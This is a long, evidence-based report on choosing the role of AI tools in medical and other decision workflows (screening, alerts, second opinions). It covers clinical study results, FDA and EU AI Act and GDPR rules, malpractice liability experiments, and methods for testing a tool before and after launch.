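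Experience may be a poor guide to who will benefit from AI. In 2024, Yu and colleagues studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays and found that years of experience did not reliably predict which of them gained. Everett and colleagues found no effect of experience in their trial with written cases either. A hospital could better identify which of its specialists will benefit by comparing their accuracy with and without the AI.

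A second opinion seems the best default for specialists facing difficult individual cases, because their own first judgement is usually worth protecting. The glaucoma simulation by Dai and Singh suggested that the second opinion need not cover every patient. For large numbers of mostly normal images, MASAI supports using a screening tool, with a specialist still reading every case.

### Junior doctors and generalists

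The PULSE results suggest that junior specialists and residents need different kinds of help. Junior specialists listed the correct diagnosis in 58% of cases but ranked it first in only 35%, so they often thought of it but ranked it too low. Residents listed it in 31% of cases and ranked it first in 23%. They usually had not thought of the correct diagnosis, which makes it harder for them to judge whether an AI's suggestion is right.

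The study also compared two ways of giving advice. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone, then saw PULSE's answer and could revise theirs. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses, and each of them corrected more diagnoses than they changed from right to wrong. Three other junior specialists and three residents saw PULSE's output together with the case.

Accuracy was similar in the two arrangements, but the comparison is weak. No resident received the advice after making a diagnosis, so the study cannot show which arrangement is better for residents. Different junior specialists worked in each arrangement, and with only three to five per group, one strong or weak doctor can change the result. As in Everett's trial, the doctors who diagnosed first also considered each case twice.

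Doctors who diagnosed before seeing PULSE's advice agreed with it more in the end. The correlation between their final success and PULSE's was 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.60 for the junior specialists who saw the advice alongside the case. Fogliato and colleagues found the opposite with veterinary radiologists. One possible reason is that the junior specialists were wrong about two thirds of the time and had good reason to defer to PULSE. Another is that PULSE's answer was the only new information they had when they reconsidered. Either way, recording a diagnosis first does not guarantee an independent final decision, and none of the five did better than PULSE alone.

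The advice helped most with the rarest diseases, which affect fewer than one person in 100,000. Junior specialists diagnosed about 26% of these cases correctly without help, but all five who used PULSE as a second opinion reached between 47% and 50%. General practitioners and the clinical officers who used AI Consult are also likely to miss conditions they seldom see. They can check whether the AI has the patient's symptoms and medicines right, but they may not know enough about a rare disease to reject a plausible but wrong suggestion. A second opinion therefore suits them as long as they can refer disputed cases to a specialist.

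A second-opinion tool does not suit cases that the generalist cannot judge at all. A family doctor who has never learned to grade retinal photographs has no useful first opinion for the AI to check. A screening tool that sends flagged patients to a specialist is a better choice there, as in the trials in Bangladesh and Rwanda.

### Trainees and the loss of skill

Trainees are less able than senior doctors to check the AI's output, and they need to learn to work without it. If they rely on it too early, they may never acquire the skill. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* argues that trainees who depend on software to spot subtle changes in the bowel may not learn to recognise them unaided. However, most of the measurements come from doctors who already had the skill.

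The best-known study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025). Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 in a trial where the examination date determined whether the software was on. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

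| Period | Examinations | Patients in whom doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when working without it. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed.

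The third row of the table shows that even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than before their centres introduced it, although chance could explain the difference. The doctors may have become worse at searching, whether or not the AI was on. But something unrelated to AI could also have lowered detection in both groups, and the study had no comparison centres without AI, so it could not rule this out.

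One possible explanation is workload. The centres performed 74% more examinations in the second period because Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, freeing them to take more patients from the waiting list. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argues that tired or hurried doctors may have found less. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The study also did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

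In the third phase of the Norwegian study, the doctors worked without AI again. After adjustment, neither group was clearly better or worse than before using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. However, the less experienced Norwegians were on average 17 months further into the study by the third phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also performed no more than 25 examinations in that phase. Pedersen and colleagues describe a similar problem with *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study in which unaided detection did not decline.

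Loss of skill is therefore plausible but unproven. The Norwegian results are also a little disappointing for training, because the less experienced doctors improved with the AI, but the improvement did not clearly last without the AI.

A role that requires trainees to judge each case before seeing the AI's output could, in theory, protect their skill better than concurrent advice. They practise searching unaided and get immediate feedback on each case, although the feedback is sometimes wrong. With concurrent advice, they mostly practise judging the AI's marks.

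There are two reasons for doubt. After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it. If AI did cause the fall in detection, regular unaided practice did not prevent it. People may also look less carefully when they know an AI will check their work. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers of mammograms found less when they expected AI support.

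None of these colonoscopy studies tested requiring doctors to make their own judgement first. Budzyń and colleagues list "cognitive forcing", which includes designs that make people think before they see the AI's answer, as a topic for future research. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". Red warnings fell among Kenya's clinical officers, but they still had the tool, so the fall does not show how they would perform without it.

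For now, the case for giving trainees a second opinion rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence. This role may also mean worse care for patients, since residents who saw PULSE's advice alongside the case did far better than residents usually did alone. A supervisor who reviews the final decision can reduce that risk.

### Members of the public

Patients know their own symptoms but usually cannot tell which ones matter or whether medical advice is sound. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or the sources they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants chose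 one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice.

When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the level of care about as well as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

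The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations. When they failed to, it was often because people had left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of these. People then left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

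Small differences in wording also changed the models' answers substantially. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and today's models are much stronger. The old models often chose the wrong level of care even when given the full description, and newer ones may do better. But the old models already recognised nearly all the conditions, so more medical knowledge alone would not have solved the communication problem. A newer chatbot would have to ask about missing symptoms and give advice that people can follow. The participants were not ill, and real patients might describe their symptoms more carefully or, if frightened, less carefully.

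A chatbot that tells patients whether they need care is a screening tool with an unusual weakness, because the patient both supplies the information and acts on the result. If a patient leaves out a symptom and then stays at home, no clinician sees the mistake. In every group of the trial, people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. In retinal screening, the patient supplies only a photograph, so the software's answer does not depend on how well patients describe their symptoms.

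AI triage for patients should therefore ask a fixed set of questions about danger signs instead of waiting for patients to mention them. It should give one clear instruction and send the answers to a clinician before anyone closes the case. The AI could move urgent patients up the clinician's queue but could not send anyone home by itself. The trial supports caution about the usual chatbot but did not test this alternative.

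### What professionals prefer

Professionals often have firm views about when to use AI. Dai and Singh cite a 2022 survey by Ho and colleagues in which 252 Australian eye-care professionals strongly preferred to use AI after the consultation rather than for an initial diagnosis, partly because they feared it would wrongly clear patients who needed a specialist.

In *Primary care provider preferences regarding artificial intelligence in point-of-care cancer screening*, Ahluwalia, Schapira and colleagues (2025) asked American primary-care clinicians how AI should report its predictions about cancer. The clinicians preferred a flag in the patient's electronic record to a smartphone app or to having the result go to a colleague. The most popular content was a recommended date for the next screening, which 52% chose for bowel cancer, 39% for breast cancer and 37% for lung cancer. Only 99 of 733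 people gave usable answers, and most of them were from one health system. The survey also did not offer a second opinion as an option, so it does not contradict the Australian survey.

These preferences are a poor guide to performance. The Australians' fear of missed cases is reasonable, but Dai and Singh's model supports putting the AI first when the base rate is low, as it is in retinal screening. Buçinca's participants disliked the designs that protected them best. As with the kidney-injury alerts, a flag in the record may be convenient without improving care.

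Staff preferences are still worth knowing, because staff may not use a tool they dislike. A hospital can use these preferences to choose between roles that perform about equally well, or to learn what it will have to explain when the better role is unpopular.

### How patients judge the expert

The AI's role can also change how competent a professional seems. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots and asked them to imagine being the patient. In one version, the technician checked the scan against a reference book. In another, the technician asked an AI to check it. In the third, an AI monitored the scan and spoke up without being asked. The technician made either no errors or two that were then corrected, and every scan ended successfully.

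| How the technician's work was checked | Perceived expertise, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Reference book | 4.6 |
| AI when the technician asked | 5.0 |
| AI automatically | 5.7 |

People rated the technician as more expert when the checks were automatic than when the technician asked the AI or used the book. The difference between asking the AI and using the book could be due to chance, so asking did not clearly make the technician seem less expert. A few participants commented that asking made the technician seem unsure, while others saw it as careful. An earlier experiment with academic advisers, which Kim and colleagues reanalysed, showed no such advantage for automatic checks.

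People thought less of the technician after an error, even when the AI caught it, while their trust in the AI changed little. A doctor might therefore dislike a second opinion that corrects mistakes in front of the patient, even if it is useful. To avoid this, the software could show disagreements only to the doctor, while the clinic tells patients that AI checks every case.

The study provides little evidence about which role is safer, because the AI was never wrong, the participants were watching a video, and the final scan was equally good in all three versions. Participants rated one arrangement higher even though it had not produced a better result, which is a good reason not to choose a role by patients' impressions alone.

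### A default role for each user

The defaults below are starting points, and a different base rate, cost of a miss or shortage of staff can change them.

| User | What the user can check | Likeliest error | Default role | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist with many mostly normal images | The whole image | Overlooking a rare case | Screening tool, with one specialist still reading every case | Randomised trial in breast screening (MASAI) |
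| Specialist with a difficult case | Most of the AI's reasoning | Dismissing good advice | Second opinion from an AI that has not seen the specialist's answer | Mostly reasoning |
| Junior doctor or generalist who can assess the case | The facts, but not every diagnosis | Missing an unfamiliar condition | Second opinion, with referral if doubt remains | Trials for better diagnoses and records, but not for patients' health; reasoning for referral |
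| Generalist who cannot assess the case | Whether the image or test is usable | Accepting the AI's result without question | Screening tool that refers flagged patients | Trials for specialists' time and faster referral; reasoning for safety |
| Trainee | Only part of the AI's reasoning | Relying on the AI and not learning | Second opinion, with a supervisor reviewing the decision | Reasoning |
| Member of the public | Their own symptoms | Leaving out a symptom or underestimating urgency | Fixed questions that set the order of a clinician's queue | Reasoning; a randomised trial found no benefit from ordinary chatbots |

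## What the law lets each role do

A hospital or bank can use these defaults only where the law allows them, and the same model can fall under different rules in different roles. In the United States, the rules for medical software depend largely on what the company sells it to do. In the European Union, some of the most important rules depend on whether a person or the software really makes the decision.

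### American rules for software that reads scans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies imaging software by what the software does with its findings. Four classes are relevant here in the federal regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in July 2026.

| Section | What the software does | Nearest role |
|---|---|---|
| 892.2080 | Notifies clinicians of an urgent scan or moves it up the list (triage) | Alert system |
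| 892.2070 | Marks places in the image that may be abnormal | Concurrent advice or second opinion |
| 892.2060 | Helps to judge whether a lesion looks like cancer | Concurrent advice or second opinion |
| 892.2090 | Marks abnormalities and helps to diagnose them | Concurrent advice or second opinion |

Vendors often call these types CADt (triage), CADe (marking) and CADx (diagnosis). *Chapter 8. Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, explains these abbreviations.

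The triage class dates from a February 2018 decision, which FDA (2020) later wrote into the federal rules. A triage product may not mark or highlight any place in the image or remove cases from the reading queue. Radiologists still read every scan in the ordinary way. According to FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, the maker must test both the software's accuracy and its effectiveness as triage, for instance by showing that clinicians review flagged images sooner. As with chest X-rays, a quicker reading does not prove that patients benefit.

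Innolitics describes one product in this class that flags suspicious mammograms within the radiologists' usual list. It flags 6.4% of examinations with a sensitivity of 84.4%, so it misses about one in six cancers. That is tolerable for triage because a radiologist will still read the unflagged mammograms, but the triage clearance does not cover using the tool's output to decide which mammograms go unread. A tool that clears patients by itself needs authorisation for that purpose, as IDx-DR has for retinal photographs.

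### Decision support that escapes the device rules

Some medical software is not legally a device at all, so its maker does not need FDA's permission to sell it. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency explains how it interprets the four conditions that Congress set for this exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026. It is guidance and does not bind anyone, but it shows which products the agency intends to regulate. To escape, software must meet all four conditions:

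1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It works from medical information such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

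The first condition excludes any AI that reads scans, whatever its role. The third excludes software for patients, so the kind of chatbot that Bean and colleagues tested is excluded if its maker intends it for diagnosis. The fourth excludes software for urgent decisions, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. FDA gives automation bias as a reason and notes that it increases under time pressure. An alarm for stroke or sepsis is therefore a device, even if it uses only the patient's record.

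FDA's examples show how a small change in the task can change a tool's legal status.

| Exempt, or FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease events from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts | Predicts such an event within the next 24 hours |
| Flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin | Assesses the risk of digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote |
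| Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Finds the abnormalities in the image itself |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |

The potassium warning also interrupts a doctor, but it is not a device. Whether an alert is a device depends on how urgent the decision is and whether the doctor can check the advice.

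None of the four conditions depends on whether the doctor decides before or after seeing the advice, so the guidance gives developers no reason to prefer a second opinion to concurrent advice. The weaker kind of second opinion, which uses only the radiologist's findings and not the scan, even has the easier route to market (third row of the table).

A large training set does not satisfy the fourth condition. FDA describes a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram report. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but it is still a device because doctors cannot see which information from the record it used, which factors drove its recommendation, or whether the test data were independent of the training data.

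The main change in 2026 concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, such software generally failed the third condition. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The software is still legally a device, so the agency could reverse this policy without new legislation.

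Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that the revision also removed time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third condition. Software for these decisions still fails the fourth condition, so the change makes little practical difference to urgent alerts. FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation", but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it is not a fundamental shift.

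### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include many medical devices and most AI that employers use to select staff or lenders use to assess creditworthiness. The credit category excludes fraud detection, so it does not cover a model that warns a bank clerk about a suspicious payment.

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the system's output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (SpringLex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk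 AI systems*, 2024).

Neither article requires a person to examine every case, so screening tools remain possible. But a recruiter who sees only the AI's shortlist can hardly oversee its rejections. Oversight would have to include reviewing some of the cases the tool cleared or rejected, and someone would need the authority to reopen them.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for hiring and credit, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

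| High-risk system | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market before its duties take effect must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an older scoring system for years without meeting the duties, but a major update would end that exemption. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. For medical devices, the European Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements where device law already gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify the details.

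### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

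The SCHUFA case made it harder for a company to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. A German bank refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA to provide information about the score and delete some data. SCHUFA replied that it only produced scores and that its customers made the decisions.

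On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Case C‑634/21* (2023) that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. TLT's *SCHUFA case* reports that, according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The judges were concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have no right to an explanation from the agency that produced the score, and the bank usually could not explain a score it had not calculated.

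The court did not say what share of refusals is too high, and a simple count could mislead. Suppose a lender's AI gives 300 applications a low score, and loan officers refuse 290 of them. The officers may have relied heavily on the scores, or some of the applicants may have had debts that any officer would have noticed. The lender could check if the officers had recorded their decisions before seeing the scores. If they had already refused 270 of the 300, the scores changed at most a small share of the outcomes, whereas only 100 initial refusals would mean that the scores led to most of the final ones. Using the AI as a second opinion, after officers have recorded a decision, therefore produces evidence of whether the officers or the AI is deciding, which the other two roles do not.

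### One sorting tool in three roles

The table applies both European laws to an AI that scores job or loan applications. The GDPR answers are inferences from the SCHUFA ruling, because the court considered only one arrangement.

| Role | Is it a solely automated decision under the GDPR? | What oversight would require under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Screening tool: staff open only applications above a cutoff | Probably yes for everyone below the cutoff, because no person considers them | Staff who check some rejected applications and can reopen them |
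| Alert system: staff handle every application, and the AI flags some as risky | Probably not, unless a flag almost always leads to rejection | Time to examine each flag, and training not to treat silence as approval |
| Second opinion: staff record a decision and then see the AI's score | Least likely, unless staff routinely switch to the AI's answer | Authority to keep the first decision |

If recruiters open only the top of a ranked list, the software has in effect rejected the other applications, so ranking applications instead of setting a cutoff does not avoid the problem.

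An AI that scores applicants would be high-risk under the AI Act in all three roles, including as a second opinion. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that only improve or check work a person has already completed, but the exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Profiling means evaluating personal matters such as people's finances or performance at work, which includes scoring applicants. The role still determines what effective oversight involves, and it has the greatest effect on whether the GDPR's restriction applies.

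### Liability for overruling the AI

A patient who sues for malpractice must generally show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. A stored alert or second opinion can be evidence of a breach. If the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist dismissed the flag, the patient can use the record to show that the radiologist had a warning.

The order of the human and AI readings may affect how jurors judge a missed finding. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment from March 2026 in which 282 mock jurors read about a patient who suffered brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read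 it both before and after the flag, as with a second opinion.

The second reading may have made the radiologist seem more careful, although the patient's injury was the same. More than half of the participants still blamed the radiologist. They judged a short written case without hearing expert witnesses, and most real claims settle out of court, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

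Jurors also respond to how often the AI is wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with more than 1,300 participants. AZmed, a software vendor, reports in *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* that 72.9% held the radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed that the AI had caught, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. The 72.9% fell to 48.8% when jurors learned that half of the AI's flags were false. A hospital whose alerts are mostly false would therefore benefit from knowing its false-alert rate.

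Following an AI's advice seems to give doctors some protection from malpractice liability. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was from 1 to 7.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | Doctor had overruled the AI |
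|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's agreement raised the rating by about 0.4 points for either dose. German physicians, whose profession supplies the expert witnesses that German courts rely on, also preferred agreement, though the difference was clear only for the nonstandard dose. These ratings concern a single invented case and are not court verdicts.

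Together, the experiments suggest that doctors have a legal incentive to agree with the AI even when they think it is wrong. Grayson Baird, who worked on the brain-bleed study, warns that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests. This incentive would weaken a second opinion, which depends on the doctor's freedom to reject it. Software could ask for a short reason whenever a doctor overrules a serious warning. The experiments did not test whether a written reason reduces liability, but the reason would at least show that the doctor had considered the warning.

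## Testing a role before launch and checking it in use

A log of first decisions, warnings and overrides may help a hospital in court. The hospital also needs it to find out whether it has put the AI in the right role, because regulatory approval does not settle that. HealthDay (2026) reports that Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for studies of all 1,357 AI devices that FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Only three devices had an evaluation of clinical effectiveness. A hospital therefore has to do much of the testing itself, in four steps:

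1. Replay past cases under each candidate role.
2. Run a silent trial on live cases.
3. Start with a few sites or staff, and keep a comparison group that works without the tool.
4. Monitor the tool for as long as it is in use.

### Replaying past cases

A replay is a simulation on old cases with known outcomes. Most of the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed were simulations of this kind. In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024) simulated three roles with 249,402 Danish mammograms. They chose thresholds that would roughly halve the number of human readings in each role.

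| Role of the AI | Sensitivity, in percentage points | Share of cases in arbitration, in percentage points | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the first reader | No clear change | +1.0 | −48.8% |
| Replaces the second reader | −1.6 | +1.2 | −48.7% |
| Clears the lowest scores and recalls the highest | +1.3 | −0.9 | −49.7% |

The first two rows used the same AI and threshold, and only the remaining radiologist differed. The second readers in this region were more experienced and more accurate, so replacing them worsened the results more. A hospital should therefore replay past cases under its own reading arrangements. It should also set the thresholds on one group of cases and test them on another. Elhakim and colleagues used the same mammograms for both, which may have made the AI look better than it was.

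*Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) reports the ARIES study, which replayed 306,839 mammograms from three English centres. The AI acted as second reader only when it agreed with the first reader. Otherwise a second person read the images as usual. Human readings fell by 42.5% when any agreement counted and by 39.6% when only agreement not to recall counted. Recalls fell from 4.4% to 4.1% of women in both versions, and cancers found fell from 8.1 to 8.0 per 1,000.

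As in other simulations, women the radiologists had not recalled had no further tests, so the replay could show how many detected cancers would have been missed with the AI, but not how many additional ones would have been found. The AI did flag 41.2% of the interval cancers. Oberije and colleagues estimate, based on experience at other centres, that using such flags to prompt another review would find 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women. Some of the researchers worked for the AI's maker. A bank that replays old loan applications has a similar gap, because it does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

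A replay also doesn't include people's reactions to the AI. Elhakim and colleagues had to simulate arbitration for new disagreements and assumed the arbitrators would be as accurate as before. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested arbitration with real people in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They replayed mammograms from two London centres with Google's AI as the second reader, and 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases.

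Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers. After arbitration, only 8.8% were marked for recall, compared with 5.9% when both initial readers were human. A replay that counted every correct flag as a cancer found would have overstated the benefit of earlier diagnosis, most of which disappeared once people reviewed the flags. The arbitrators often had good reason to doubt the AI, which had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cancers where they overruled it and the position was on record.

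### The silent trial

A silent trial tests the tool on current patients, machines and data connections. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys will need surgery. On old images, it had a 90% chance of ranking a kidney that needed surgery above one that did not. In the silent trial, this fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney.

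The new patients were younger, but the main cause was the image format. The researchers had developed the model on JPEG files, but the new images were PNGs. Converting them raised the figure to about 85%. The team then retrained the model, which reached about 91% in a second silent trial. Because the first trial was also silent, the faulty version had not affected any child's treatment.

A silent trial can also show that a threshold is out of date. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial of Google's AI at 12 London sites in two screening services. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set the thresholds using images from around 2016. Since then, the services had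 acquired newer machines and the readers had become more selective.

For this situation, Kelly and colleagues required the AI's recall rate to be no more than 2 percentage points above the first readers' and predicted arbitrations to stay below 2.5 times the usual number. After about two weeks, they raised the AI's thresholds. Its recall rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, which just met the recall limit, but only to 10.0% at the second, where the human rate was 4.7%. The second service would have needed another adjustment before launch.

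Two weeks may be enough to measure how many cases a tool flags, but measuring sensitivity takes longer. The whole trial covered 9,266 women, of whom 73 had cancers found at screening. With 73 cancers, a measured sensitivity of 85% would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* points out that silent trials have no standard method. A hospital should therefore write down its own limits and the length of the trial in advance.

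### GEMINI: 17 workflows on the same women

The GEMINI study is a good model for comparing roles because it combined a silent trial with a small live test. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,889 women at a Scottish screening service in 2023. Two people read every woman's mammograms as usual, without seeing the AI's results. Before collecting any data, the researchers specified 17 workflows to compare. They assessed every workflow on the same women, so differences between patients could not explain the results.

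In the live part, if the AI flagged the images of a woman who was not going to be recalled, two or three senior readers looked at them again with the AI's marks in view. This second opinion could add a recall but not cancel one. The readers reviewed images from 1,345 women, recalled 55 and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that ordinary screening had found. The live part therefore included further tests for women whom only the AI had flagged, which a replay does not.

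The researchers simulated the other roles from the stored results. The table shows four of the workflows compared with ordinary double reading.

| Workflow | Evidence | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can reopen a decision not to recall | Live | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| AI replaces the second reader when it and the first reader agree not to recall | Simulated | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
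| AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | Simulated | One fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
| First two workflows combined | Part live, part simulated | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

A service with too few readers might prefer the third workflow, while one that wants to find more cancers might prefer the combination. The 31% saving assumes that one person does each extra review. If three people do it, as sometimes happened in the study, the saving falls to 19%. Most of the extra reviews (63%) took no more than 30 seconds. Reviewers often dismissed a flag because the marked area looked the same on older images, which the AI did not use.

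The estimated gain of 1.0 per 1,000 women is imprecise because it is based on only eleven cancers. A simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.8. The simulated savings also depend on first readers remaining as careful when they know that no second person will check their work. De Vries and colleagues do not yet have data on interval cancers from the three years after screening, so they cannot say how many cancers both the readers and the AI missed.

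The study also revealed practical failures. An old software fault kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and the AI could not read another 1,260 examinations. The percentages in the table exclude these women, so the benefit to the whole service would have been smaller.

### Starting with a comparison group

Once the tool has passed the silent trial, a hospital can switch it on for some cases, chosen at random. EDITH, the British breast-screening trial, randomises clinic days, which a single hospital could copy. The first Kenyan study of AI Consult randomised clinicians. When days are randomised, the same staff work with and without the AI, so habits they learn on AI days may carry over to other days. Randomising staff reduces this problem but requires more of them because their skill varies.

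The comparison should include cases the AI cannot handle. In EDITH, if the AI cannot read a woman's images, two people read them as usual, but she stays in her assigned group for the analysis. According to ISRCTN, the trial's measures also include AI failures, arbitrations and readers' behaviour, such as how long they have been reading without a break. A simple before-and-after comparison is weaker because staffing, equipment and patients may change when the AI is introduced.

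### What to measure in each role

| Role | Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening tool | Misses among cleared cases | Re-read a random sample and follow cleared patients through registries |
| Screening tool | Arbitration load | Multiply the number of arbitrations by the people and minutes each one takes |
| Alert system | Lead time | In the silent trial, measure the time from the alert to the first sign that staff had noticed the problem |
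| Alert system | Positive predictive value | Count true alerts as a share of all alerts, and flagged patients with the condition as a share of all flagged patients |
| Alert system | Response rate | Count how often staff act in time, separately for true and false alerts |
| Second opinion | Changes for better and for worse | Compare the first and final decisions with the settled answer |
| Second opinion | Time added | Time all cases, including those in which the person changes nothing |

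A hospital should measure lead time while the alerts are silent, because a visible alert may prompt the test that later counts as the first sign. For second opinions, it should report improvements and harms separately. If doctors revise 50 diagnoses, 35 for the better and 15 for the worse, the net gain is 20. A tool that leads to 21 better diagnoses and one worse one has the same net gain but harms the care of one patient instead of 15.

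### How many cleared cases to check

Suppose a hospital re-reads 3,000 randomly chosen cases that the AI cleared and finds no misses. If the true miss rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The shortcut is as follows:

Highest plausible miss rate after a clean audit = 3 ÷ number of cases checked

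This limit rises to 1.6 per 1,000 with one miss in 3,000 cases, and to 2.6 per 1,000 with three.

If the AI misses the disease in 1 in 1,000 of the cases it clears, it can miss a large share of all cases of a rare disease. The highest plausible share missed is the highest plausible miss rate multiplied by the share of cases the AI clears, divided by the disease's base rate. The table shows this figure for an audit of 3,000 cleared cases that found no misses.

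| Example | True cases per 1,000 arrivals | Share of arrivals cleared | Share of true cases the AI could still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
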